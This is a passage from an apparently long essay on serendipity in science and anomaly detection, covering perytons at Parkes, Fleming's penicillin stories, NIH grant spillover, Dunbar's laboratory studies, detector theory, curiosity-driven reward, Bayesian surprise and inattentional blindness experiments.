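Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese researcher, presented low ozone readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984. He had about a year of data and did not claim a trend, and his report attracted little attention.

### Lunch at the Parkes telescope

Perytons were easy to notice, and the important step was identifying their source. They were brief radio bursts that astronomers kept finding in data from the Parkes telescope in Australia. In each burst the high frequencies arrived slightly before the low ones, as they do in a signal that has crossed a great distance in space. The first fast radio burst, which astronomers at the same telescope reported in 2007, had the same pattern. It was an extremely powerful flash that seemed to come from another galaxy. But perytons appeared in all thirteen of the telescope's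 beams at once, which suggested a nearby source, and they tended to arrive around midday. Some astronomers began to suspect that the 2007 burst was also local interference.

Emily Petroff and colleagues solved the problem in 2015, in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*. The observatory had recently installed a monitor that recorded interference over a much wider range of frequencies than the telescope used. When three perytons arrived in a single week that January, the monitor showed a burst each time at about 2.4 gigahertz, the frequency microwave ovens use. The team ran the ovens on site and at first produced no perytons. They succeeded when they opened an oven's door before the timer had finished, with the telescope at the right angle. Opening the door early makes the oven emit a short burst as its microwave source shuts down.

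Search software had easily picked out the bursts, and the experts at Parkes had rightly suspected a local source for years. Everyone there knew that microwave ovens emit radio waves, but they had no record of the relevant frequencies at the time of a burst, just as the imagined biochemical laboratory would have had no camera for its dye. Identifying the source also helped confirm that the 2007 burst was a real discovery, since it did not share the perytons' other features. Astronomers have since found many more fast radio bursts.

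### Missing cases and tidy stories

The historical record's bias towards successes extends to near misses, because these stories were told only after somebody eventually succeeded. Historians looked up Roberts and Tyndall because of penicillin, and cosmologists remembered McKellar, Shmaonov and Ohm because of Penzias and Wilson. If nobody had found the microwave background, Ohm's missing 3 K would look like a rounding problem in an old engineering report.

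These stories also change as they are retold. A reviewer of Macfarlane's book in the London Review of Books blamed scientific journals, whose conventions discourage authors from describing people, motives or the order of events, so scientists have to supply these from memory, often decades later. In 1945 Fleming said that the mould had blown in through the window from Praed Street. The following year he told one audience that he had no idea where it came from and another that it had dropped in through the window. He told his Nobel audience that he had referred to penicillin in one or two publications up to 1936, but the reviewer counted 27 papers and lectures between 1930 and 1940 and found no mention of it. *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* notes a similar disagreement about the plate that led to lysozyme. Fleming believed the bacteria on it had come from his own nose, while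 his assistant Victor Allison thought they had drifted in from the air.

These discrepancies are small, but they affect the details that matter here, namely what the discoverer expected, what he was looking for and when he understood what he had. A story about a prepared mind is also more satisfying than one about a man who kept dirty plates and tested nearly everything. Fleming used to advise never neglecting an extraordinary appearance, though he added that it usually turns out to be a false alarm. Nobody counted his false alarms, so nobody can say what share of the oddities he followed up was worth the time.

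## How often research yields the unexpected

Nobody counted how many of Fleming's unexpected observations led nowhere, but researchers have since tried to count unexpected results in ordinary science, whether or not they led anywhere. Some compare the research that funders paid for with the results it produced. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in laboratories and recorded what scientists said when an experiment surprised them.

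### Papers that stray from their grants

Patient groups and members of Congress have long pressed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, to aim its money at particular diseases, and the NIH has long resisted. The first director of its grants programme wrote in 1946 that side paths in research often lead to more important findings than the original line of work. For decades, neither side had much large-scale data.

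Since 2008 the NIH has tagged its grants with categories such as breast cancer, sleep research or nanotechnology, with an average of about six per grant. It does not tag the papers that result, so Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpectedness in medical research*, trained software to do it. They used grant summaries that the NIH had already tagged, setting aside a tenth for testing. The software turned each summary into a list of word frequencies, gave less weight to words that appear in nearly every summary, and learned which words go with which category. On a typical test grant, four-fifths of the categories assigned by either the software or the NIH were assigned by both. The team then ran the software on the papers' summaries and called a category unexpected if a paper had it but its grant did not.

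The sample covered 90,962 grants and about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs. In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one unexpected category. Some of the NIH's categories are near-synonyms, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". When the team merged all the categories into 32 groups, the figure fell to 58%. Far fewer papers left their grant's subject entirely, with only 13% sharing no category with the grant, or 11% after merging.

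Classification errors explain little of this. The team randomly removed unexpected categories at the rate at which the software had wrongly assigned each one in testing. Afterwards, 66% of the pairings still had at least one unexpected category. Two expert reviewers also classified the grants and papers from 38 pairs by disease, without knowing which belonged together. They found a new disease in 18 of the 19 pairs where the software had found one, and in 4 of the 19 where it had not.

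An unexpected category does not show that a discovery was accidental. A grant's summary is only a short plan, and papers appeared on average more than three years after the funding began, so investigators had plenty of time to change direction deliberately. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators. Shared funding also raises the count. The 1.25 million pairings involve only about 716,000 different papers, so many papers credit more than one grant. A paper on both cancer and diabetes that credits one grant for each disease would count as unexpected twice, even though each grant funded research on its intended disease.

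The measure also doesn't account for the value of a finding, so a dull result on a new topic counts as much as a cure. The most-cited papers differed in topic from their grants about as often as the rest. The measure can miss accidental discoveries too. A grant to study staphylococci and a paper on penicillin would probably both be classed under infectious diseases, so the software might well have recorded Fleming's discovery as expected.

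In a conference abstract, Yaqub and Bhaven Sampat, one of Aslan's co-authors, called serendipity "a hypothesis, not a fact". Before his work with Aslan, Sampat had linked NIH grants to the papers they produced, the papers to patents that cited them, and the patents to drugs on the market. Mark McKenna, who reviewed the drug work for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, reports that nearly half of the drugs could be traced to a grant for a different disease area. This measure is closer to benefits because doctors prescribe these drugs. But a patent can cite a paper for a minor point, and a link to a grant doesn't show that the drug needed it. McKenna adds that some scientists may have applied to a particular disease institute because it had money, in which case the mismatch already existed when they applied.

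"Spillover" is a better word than "serendipity" for these unexpected results, and Yaqub's group often uses it. It appears in the title of a companion paper on HIV funding by Yaqub, Josie Coburn and Duncan Moore (2024), which CORDIS lists among the publications of his project, *Serendipity in Research and Innovation*.

One result from the NIH data bears on whether goals suppress the unexpected. Some grants answer an official request for research on a narrow topic. Aslan and colleagues found that papers from these grants were a few percentage points more likely than others to have an unexpected category, even after adjusting for grant size. Scientists working towards a goal set by someone else evidently still depart from it. An optimizer with a fixed score is not free to do that, so the finding is better evidence about people than about targets.

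### What scientists do with a surprise

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He focused on their weekly meetings, where scientists presented and argued about new data, because he found that they often could not remember afterwards how an idea had developed.

Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, a paper Dunbar co-wrote, analysed twelve meetings at three laboratories. The scientists discussed 165 experiments, with these outcomes:

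| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Results discussed | 417 |
| Results that contradicted the scientists' predictions | 223 |
| Contradictions that the scientists first blamed on the method | 196 |
| Contradictions that they followed up | 154 |
| Follow-ups that gave the same odd result again | 84 |
| Repeated results that they then explained with theory | 51 |

More than half of the results were unexpected, and for 88% of those the scientists first looked for a mistake, such as the wrong incubation temperature. In interviews they said, in effect, that mistakes are common, which is a good reason to suspect one. They then repeated the experiment, changed the method or ran similar controls, the comparison conditions that show what happens without the supposed cause. They offered a theoretical explanation for 12% of the unexpected results at first, and for 61% of those that recurred.

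The scientists noticed unexpected results easily, because every prediction gave them something to compare a result with. Most of the work went into working out what caused those results. Much of this doesn't require broad knowledge; a robot can run an experiment twice, for example. If the imagined laboratory had rebuilt its failed plasmid and tested it again with a control, the culture would have died a second time while the control lived. That would have ruled out a broken incubator, but it would not have shown that the plasmid coded for an antibiotic.

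The scientists Dunbar studied tended to ignore an unexpected result if it came early in a project and contradicted only a working assumption made to get the experiment running. They paid attention if the result came late or contradicted a central belief of the field.

Discussion with colleagues made a large difference. Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker counted 176 exchanges about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones at four meetings of one laboratory, although the unexpected findings were slightly fewer in number. At a meeting of another laboratory, a researcher drew eleven conclusions about how HIV works, and colleagues narrowed, widened, replaced or rejected seven of them.

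Dunbar also recorded a discovery as it happened. A researcher had expected one kind of immune cell to travel to the heart and another to the joints, but found both kinds in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the two kinds had in common. Over several rounds of argument, the group concluded that entering an organ and starting disease there, which everyone had assumed were one process, must be separate. Dunbar asked the researcher four times over the next nine months how the discovery had come about, and the researcher never recalled that the others had shared in the reasoning.

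The groups' knowledge was mixed, but nearly all the analogies they drew came from within biology. Of the 99 analogies Dunbar found in sixteen meetings, 40 compared something with the same organism, 57 with another organism, such as a gene in malaria with a similar gene in clams, and only two came from outside biology. The speakers used those two to explain a point, not to form a hypothesis. Wide knowledge of biology helped these scientists, which goes far beyond a single experiment but is much narrower than general knowledge of the world. Software supplied some of that knowledge. In 31 of the 57 comparisons with other organisms, the scientists had typed a gene's sequence into a database and looked for genes like it. The program needed no understanding of either organism to find a match, and the biologists worked out what the match meant.

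The better laboratories may still have drawn on a broader range of findings than the worse ones. According to *Kevin Dunbar*, a short write-up of a talk he gave in 2010, laboratories that made little progress tended to explain a finding in one bacterium using only other findings in that bacterium. This is only a hint, because it comes from four laboratories. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) used a change in library cataloguing rules to study what happens when scientists come across work they weren't looking for. It found that not all of them benefit, so contact with new information isn't enough by itself.

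### The claim that 30% to 50% of discoveries are accidental

Newspapers and websites often repeat that between 30% and 50% of all scientific discoveries are accidental in some sense. Gulf News, for example, credits the figure to a 2004 book, *Scientific and Technological Thinking*. The relevant chapter is by Dunbar and Jonathan Fugelsang, who counted unexpected results in their laboratory studies. Most of those results were not discoveries of any kind. About one in eight of the 417 results in the table was a surprise that recurred when the experiment was repeated and led the scientists to a theoretical explanation. Nobody measured how many of those turned out to be important.

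Even as a share of results, the percentage depends on which results are counted. In the four meetings that Dunbar and Baker studied, 18 findings were unexpected, 22 were expected, and another 30 came from exploratory experiments for which the scientists had made no prediction. The unexpected share is 45% without the exploratory findings and 26% with them. Dunbar and Baker had also picked that laboratory because it had plenty of both expected and unexpected findings. Dunbar did not think that accident explains most discoveries. Times Higher Education reported that he told a conference there is some truth in the idea but "a large myth surrounding it too".

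Studies that do count discoveries mostly give lower figures. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, call the true rate unclear and list three estimates. In 1996 Campanario found that scientists credited serendipity in 8.3% of commentaries on their own highly cited papers. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (2014) gives the sample size as 205 commentaries, so the percentage represents about 17 of them. A 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers gave 17%. The highest estimate, 33%, comes from a paper on cancer drugs.

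*Predictable serendipity* (A. Krauss, 2026) is the largest count of major discoveries. It covers more than 750, including all 533 that won Nobel Prizes up to 2022, according to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post about the study. About one in six involved a reported moment of serendipity. Such reports may be inaccurate, since Dunbar's researcher could not have given a reliable account of his own discovery a week later.

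### Would someone else have found it?

Even if one major discovery in six began with an accident, a society without such accidents would lose those discoveries only if nobody would have made them another way. Robert Merton, who gave serendipity its technical definition, also argued that most discoveries are "multiples", which several people make independently once a field is ready for them. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection.

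*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) looks for multiple discoveries in citation records. A breakthrough can displace an older paper as the one that later authors cite, and the study counts papers that independently displace the same older one as multiple discoveries. It concludes that breakthroughs are typically made more than once, independently, as Merton thought.

The other paper, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), corrects a flaw in the usual measure of breakthroughs. That measure gives a paper a high score when later authors cite it without citing the work it builds on. If two papers announce the same discovery and one cites the other, later authors tend to cite both, which lowers the score. The corrected measure revealed many simultaneous breakthroughs that the old one had missed. Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive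 paper?* (2026) reports that the analysis covered 55 million papers. However, "simultaneous" includes cases in which the same scientists split one breakthrough over several papers, and those cases are not evidence that anyone else would have made it.

In *Predictable serendipity*, Krauss argues that discoveries people call lucky tend to come soon after a new tool, such as the discharge tube that revealed X-rays or the spectrograph that detected a planet around another star. Multiples should therefore be common, since anyone with the tool could have made the same observation. This fits Dyson's count of revolutions driven by tools, and it makes the particular discoverer look less important. Accidents still matter, since Krauss also finds that the surprises commonly came from exploratory research, in which people use a new instrument to see what is there. A narrow predictor that uses the instrument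 only to raise its score is not exploring in this sense.

When two teams independently make the same discovery, it did not depend on one particular accident, but it could still have depended on accidents of that kind. The floppy-eared rabbits, the effect of daylight on irradiated bacteria and the pulsars of 1967 each had two observers who were looking for something else. These cases don't support the reply that planned research would have made the discoveries anyway. Support would have to come from cases where one team found by accident what another was deliberately searching for, as the Princeton group was with its receiver for the microwave background. Citation records can't identify such cases because they don't show how each team came upon its result.

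Multiple discovery also depends on having many observers who work differently. If one laboratory discards an anomaly, another may keep it because its staff have other interests or put their plates near a window. A thousand laboratories running the same optimizer with the same score would tend to discard the same anomalies. Because the historical rate of multiple discovery comes from human scientists, it may overestimate what automated research would recover.

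The evidence supports a weak version of the argument's first premise. Unexpected results are routine, and at least some major discoveries began with one. No one knows how much of the benefit of science depends on them, and the University of Sussex's *Serendipity in research and innovation*, the page that announced Yaqub's project, said there was little evidence even on how often serendipity happens. Measuring this dependence would require estimating how much later each discovery would have come without the accident, and how much harm the delay would have done. For the microwave background, the delay would have been about a year and the harm small. For a drug like penicillin, each year of delay would have meant many more deaths, but no rival search was under way in 1928 from which to estimate how long the delay would have been.

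## What theory says about detecting and ranking anomalies

The scientists whom Kevin Dunbar recorded noticed unexpected results easily because they had predicted what each experiment would show. Software can also compare millions of results with predictions. An anomaly detector scores every item by how unusual it is, and people then look at the items with the highest scores. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out a good deal about what these scores can mean, and about how weakly a result's unusualness may be related to its importance.

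### How detectors score unusualness

Many detectors use past data to estimate a probability density, a curve that is higher around values where the data are more concentrated. They give an item a high anomaly score if it falls where the curve is low. Other detectors measure distance instead, for example from each item to its fifth-nearest neighbour. These give a galaxy a high score if few others resemble it in colour and shape.

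*RIFT* (2026) sets out the steps of a popular method called the isolation forest. The software takes a random sample of the data, picks one of the measurements at random, and splits the sample in two at a random cut-off between that measurement's smallest and largest values. It keeps splitting each part the same way until every point is alone or it reaches a set limit. A point far from the rest usually ends up alone after a few splits. In an example in *Combining outlier analysis algorithms to identify new physics at the LHC* (2020), an anomalous point took four splits to isolate and an ordinary one took thirteen.

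The software repeats this with many samples and averages the number of splits. The usual score is

score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of splits for the point and c is the number expected for a typical point in a sample of that size. A typical point scores 0.5, and a point that is very easy to isolate scores close to 1. For samples of 256 points, c is about 10.2, so an average of four splits gives a score of 0.76 and an average of thirteen gives 0.41.

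These methods need no examples of discoveries and no information about what the numbers stand for. This makes them attractive for finding things nobody thought to look for, but it also causes many of their failures.

### The same data can give different outliers

A reversible change to the data can stop a density-based detector from flagging an anomaly. In the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the density is 0.399 at 0 and about 0.0000015 at 5, so the detector flags the 5. Applying the cumulative distribution function replaces each value with the share of the distribution that lies below it, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 5 becomes 0.9999997. The new values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere in that range and the detector scores both points the same. The change loses no information, since the new values can be converted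 back into the old ones.

Density measures how crowded the points are, and a new description can change it by stretching or squeezing the scale on which they lie. The new density at a point equals the old density divided by the amount of stretching there. The cumulative distribution function stretches the scale at each point by the old density, so the new density is 1 at every point.

The value 0.9999997 still lies at the extreme end of the scale, and only about one value in 3.5 million exceeds it under either description. But calling it anomalous for that reason assumes that extreme values are the strange ones, which the data alone can't establish. The band from −0.063 to 0.063 contains 5% of a standard normal distribution, just as the two tails beyond ±1.96 do, and somebody checking for a jammed sensor might well be more suspicious of readings in the middle.

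Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a detector that has learned the true distribution exactly cannot guarantee finding anomalies from density alone, because densities depend on how the data are represented. Stretching just one of the measurements, in a way that can be reversed, can give the points almost any chosen set of densities. When each item has two or more measurements, a reversible change can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution the same.

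For example, suppose an image consists of near-black pixels and a few white ones, and both groups have the same density. This is possible because the white pixels are almost identical to one another, while the near-black ones spread across a range of the colour scale a thousand times as wide. A detector with perfect knowledge of the distribution flags a particular dark grey and neither of the two groups, although most people would call the white pixels the outliers.

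Researchers have to choose how to describe their data, though in ordinary research nobody does this to fool a detector. An astronomer can record a star's brightness as the energy received or as a magnitude, a logarithmic scale, and the two versions can have different outliers. An isolation forest is unaffected by a change of units because it always cuts between the smallest and largest values, but switching to a logarithmic scale changes where its cuts tend to fall.

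Le Lan and Dinh argue that anomaly detection requires prior knowledge, which usually enters through a choice of how to describe the data that nobody has justified. One way to make that knowledge explicit is to divide the density of the ordinary data by a second density, for the anomalies. Describing the data differently rescales both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But choosing the second density means guessing what the anomalies look like.

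Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, come to a similar view of out-of-distribution detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Suppose ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and values from a new source follow one centred on 2. A detector that has learned the first curve perfectly will flag −3, though the new source almost never produces such a value. It ranks a random new value as stranger than a random ordinary one about 86% of the time. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because it treats larger values as stranger. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened a model's fit to ordinary images, it got better at detecting images from a different source.

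In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied whether software can learn this task when it trains only on ordinary data. They call the task learnable if some method's error approaches the best achievable as the training data grow, whatever foreign data turn up later. They proved that no method can do this in general when ordinary and foreign data may overlap. The training data look the same whichever foreign data are coming, so the method must use one rule for every case, even though the best rule varies. Learning can fail even without overlap, but it becomes possible in narrower settings, such as when the foreign images differ clearly from the ordinary ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting any detector to work everywhere.

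Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are less pessimistic, noting that OOD detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which lets the amount of training data needed vary from case to case. The theorems therefore rule out a universal guarantee, but a detector can still be useful in a particular laboratory.

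The knowledge these results require may be narrow. In the imagined biochemical laboratory, any microbiologist could make a fairly good guess about which anomalies to look for, such as cultures that die when they were forecast to grow.

### What a predictor leaves out

A predictor can detect anomalies only in the quantities it predicts. To detect the dead culture as an anomaly, the imagined laboratory's software would have to forecast biomass as well as yield, which would take some additional code but no knowledge of medicine.

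A system can miss an anomaly because it discards the information that would reveal it. A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other because it shares a feature that separates the two animals. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each picture by how far its features lay from those of the training pictures. The score ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, although the pictures contained that information.

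Training a network with an extra category for "anything else" helps only if the designer guesses well what unfamiliar things it will meet. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then did well at assigning bottles and cans to the extra category, but failed with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

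Larger models trained on more varied data did better, as one would expect if breadth matters, but they improved slowly. On a difficult test, any detector using the largest model's features would have had an error of more than 5%, even though that model was trained on internet-scale image data. The actual detectors did much worse because they could not identify which features mattered. The features that were best for detecting one kind of foreign image made the detector worse at finding other kinds.

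### Ten objects in ten million

Important anomalies are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a survey contains 10 million objects, of which 10 matter to science. A detector flags 10,000 objects, including 9 of those 10, and an expert needs five minutes to check each flagged object. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| What the expert checks | Objects | Important ones among them | Precision | Hours needed |
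|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001% | about 833,000 |
| Whatever the detector flags | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% | 833 |
| Flagged objects that pass a second filter | 108 | 8 | 7.4% | 9 |

Although the detector wrongly flags only about one unimportant object in a thousand, the expert still has to look at some 1,100 flagged objects for each important one. Checking all the flagged objects takes about five months of full-time work. That may be worthwhile for finding a new kind of star, but it would be impractical if each check took a day at the laboratory bench, because the work would then take 10,000 working days, or about 40 years.

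In the last row, a second filter has removed 99% of the false alarms and lost one important object. The knowledge needed to build such a filter depends on what the false alarms are. If they are mostly satellite trails and faulty pixels, a specialist in the instrument can describe them, or an active learning system can learn to recognize them from the expert's labels. If they are mostly real objects of no interest, filtering them out requires judging significance, and broad knowledge could save the expert a great deal of time.

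### Uranus and Mercury

A reliable anomaly still doesn't show what needs to change. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the positions astronomers calculated using Newton's law of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each assumed an unseen planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's position.

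In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the sun was shifting slightly faster than Newton's law predicted. Astronomers now put the difference at 43 arcseconds, or about a hundredth of a degree, per century. He again proposed unseen matter, this time close to the sun. When a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault reported a dark spot crossing the sun's face, Le Verrier accepted it as the missing planet, which became known as Vulcan. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades without success. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

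In both cases, a detector would have registered a persistent gap between the predicted and observed positions. Each prediction combined a law of gravity, a list of bodies and a set of measurements. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a failed prediction shows only that something in such a combination is wrong, not which part.

Wider reading would hardly have helped Le Verrier, because the theory he needed did not exist yet. He knew as much about planetary orbits as anyone alive, and another unseen planet was a sensible guess after Neptune. Follow-up observations counted against his explanation when astronomers searched for Vulcan and failed to find it. The dead culture is an easier version of the same problem, because microbiologists already know the possible explanations.

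### Rewarding an algorithm for surprise

Since nobody knows how to score a useful discovery directly, some researchers reward algorithms for surprise instead. In the simplest version, the algorithm predicts what will happen after each of its actions, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

reward = (predicted outcome − actual outcome)²

As the predictor learns, familiar situations stop producing reward, so the algorithm has to look for it in unfamiliar ones. A laboratory that ran this algorithm with a biomass predictor would receive a large reward when the culture died. That reward would encourage it to try similar plasmids, which the yield optimizer learned to avoid.

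Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents never received the game score, but those using one kind of learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and one agent found its way through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues suggest that this worked because game designers use new sights to lead players on, so novelty and progress go together. Nobody has designed chemistry so that novel results lead to progress.

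The predictor's representation mattered here too. The learned features came from a network trained to identify the action the agent had just taken. Burda and colleagues note that such features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. But features from a network with random, untrained weights, which contains no knowledge of the world, did almost as well, beating random play in 70% of the games. In environments this simple, preserving most of what was on the screen was apparently enough.

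Rewarding an agent for prediction error fails when something is inherently unpredictable. The usual example is the "noisy TV", a screen that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button. The agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so it keeps being rewarded for pressing. Burda and colleagues put a noisy TV in a maze where the agent also received a reward for reaching the last room. It slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably. In a laboratory, a loose sensor cable or an erratic incubator would be a noisy TV, and an algorithm that pursued raw prediction error might spend its budget on the faulty equipment.

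A remedy is to reward only the part of the error that learning can remove. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed rewarding the drop in error after each round of learning. Their own method trains a second network to estimate how much error would remain however long the predictor trained, and subtracts that estimate:

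reward = current error − error that learning cannot remove

A noisy screen with a current error of 10 and an irreducible error of 10 gives a reward of 10 − 10 = 0. An unfamiliar but regular process with a current error of 6 and an irreducible error of 1 gives a reward of 6 − 1 = 5. In its developers' tests, the method learned faster than several older ones, but only in a small grid world that they had designed to contain both kinds of event. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes a different reward based on learning progress, still described exploration around distractions like the noisy screen as an open problem.

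This kind of remedy may not remove every distraction. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward that would give an algorithm no reason to watch a screen flipping among a few preset pictures, but could keep it watching forever if the pictures were always new. A laboratory has many regularities that are new, learnable and useless, such as how the readings change when the cleaners prop the door open.

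Curiosity of this kind also ends too early. Once the predictor has learned that a certain plasmid kills the culture, the deaths are no longer surprising and the reward disappears. The algorithm moves on even though it has learned to predict the effect of an antibiotic, because nothing in its reward depends on whether the effect is useful. Fleming could already predict that the mould would stop staphylococci when he wrote that it might be useful as an antiseptic, so his interest in penicillin had a different source.

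### Bayesian surprise

Another approach measures how much a result changes an observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer who holds several hypotheses M, each with a probability P(M). After the observer sees the data D, Bayes' theorem gives new probabilities P(M|D). For a list of separate hypotheses, the Bayesian surprise is

S = sum over all M of P(M|D) × log₂( P(M|D) / P(M) )

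Bayesian surprise is zero if the data leave the probability of every hypothesis unchanged. Itti and Baldi measure it in "wows", and one wow corresponds to a doubling of the probability of one hypothesis.

Suppose that a microbiologist gives a 10% chance to the idea that the plasmid's product kills bacteria, and a 90% chance to some ordinary fault. She rebuilds the plasmid and tests it again, and the culture dies again. She thinks this outcome had a 90% chance if the product kills bacteria and a 10% chance if a fault was to blame. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so she should now consider them equally likely. The Bayesian surprise is

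0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) = 1.16 − 0.42 = 0.74

The exact string of digits on the biomass meter might have had a one-in-a-million chance under either hypothesis. A detector that scores improbability would rank it far above the second death, which had an 18% chance overall. But the digits are equally likely under both hypotheses, so they don't change her beliefs and their Bayesian surprise is zero.

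Bayesian surprise handles the noisy TV problem fairly well. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this case the "snow-screen paradox". Every frame of television static is extremely improbable, but once viewers have concluded that the set is showing static, they learn nothing from further frames. Bayesian surprise also stays the same however the data are re-encoded.

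This measure of surprise also matches human attention fairly well. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips, and 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average. The figure rose to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at. Their program computed surprise from simple features such as colour and motion, with no information about what the clips showed. This is good evidence about the first step, noticing, and suggests that noticing can happen without much understanding.

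Judging significance takes more than computing surprise, because surprise depends on which hypotheses are considered. If the microbiologist had considered only a faulty incubator and a contaminated medium, the second death would have shifted her beliefs between those two, and the antibiotic would not have come up. The formula also has no term for how important a hypothesis is. Her 0.74 would be the same if the hypothesis had been that one shelf of the incubator runs warm. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise to guide a language model's search for discoveries, but the hypotheses and prior beliefs come from the language model, which was trained on a very wide range of text.

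### Putting the breadth somewhere else

Defenders of narrow AI can accept all of this and still deny that a predictor needs a broad world model. They can argue that a separate component, such as a literature search or a human expert, could supply the knowledge from outside the task, so only the system as a whole needs broad knowledge.

The mathematics is on their side. The expected benefit of following up a result is

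the sum over possible explanations of (probability of the explanation × value if it is true) − cost of the follow-up

Estimates of how likely an explanation is and how valuable it would be if true can come from different sources. A narrow predictor can help show that a faulty incubator is an unlikely explanation, and someone else can point out that a new antibiotic would be very valuable. Even a 1% chance of a new antibiotic may justify a week's work, and if there is a 90% chance that a shelf is too warm, it makes sense to move a rack. The ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommend is split in a similar way, between a density learned from ordinary data and one that represents what anomalies might look like.

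Existing ideas about AI design also allow for such a division. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's AI agents do not explore out of curiosity in the technical sense, because they don't choose actions to improve a model of their environment. But it treats curiosity as a property of a whole system, in which the predicting part can be a set of written hypotheses, a memory or a separate network. Penzias and Wilson and the Princeton group divided the work in much the same way.

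In the imagined laboratory, a robot would repeat any experiment that produced an unexpected death, alongside a control. If the deaths recurred, the software would compare the plasmid's sequence with a database of known genes and send the matches and the raw readings to a microbiologist. None of the automated steps requires knowledge of what antibiotics are for.

The design does depend on what each component passes to the next, because later components can't recover information that an earlier one discarded. An expert who receives only a table of yields is therefore no better off than the optimizer. The receiving component also has to interpret the information correctly, which Doroshkevich and Novikov failed to do with Ohm's paper.

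Another weakness of a literature search is that someone has to decide what to ask. A search for why engineered bacteria die would probably bring up contamination and proteins that burden the cell. To find the literature on antibiotics, the searcher must already suspect that killing bacteria is a useful property of the product. A sequence database avoids this problem when the new gene resembles a known one, but the gene for a truly new antibiotic might match nothing.

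Human experts don't need a query, but they have limited time and specialized knowledge. The microbiologist who would recognize an antibiotic might see nothing special in an unusual dye. A laboratory could also show each flagged result to a chemist and a physicist, but that would triple the 833 hours in the invented survey. This is more practical when fewer results are flagged, so much depends on the filter between the detector and the experts. If that filter has to discard real but unimportant results, it must contain the knowledge needed to assess significance.

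The separate-component reply therefore refutes the claim that each predictor needs a broad world model, but it fails as a defence of narrow AI working alone. If people supply the broad understanding, their workload grows with the number of flags. A general AI model could read the flags instead. The system would then no longer consist only of narrow AI, but the model would only have to answer questions about flagged results, which Aguirre's Tool AI and Bengio's Scientist AI would both be allowed to do.

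## Experiments on people and AI models

A general AI model or a human expert can take over interpreting a detector's flags only if they report the odd things in front of them. Psychologists and AI researchers have tested this by planting something odd in a task and counting how many people or models mention it. Unlike the famous case histories, these experiments also record the misses.

### People who miss a gorilla

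In 1999 the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a video of two teams passing basketballs and asked them to count the passes made by the team in white. About halfway through, someone in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the picture, beat their chest and left. Around half of the viewers missed the gorilla, though almost everyone notices it when they watch without a task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to report something visible because your attention is on another task.

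Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, tested whether having a hypothesis makes people less likely to notice something unexpected in data. They invented the body mass index and one day's step count for 1,786 people, so that plotting one against the other shows a waving gorilla. One group of students was asked to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differ in their average number of steps, and then to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other students were only asked what they concluded from the data. The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for the students without hypotheses.

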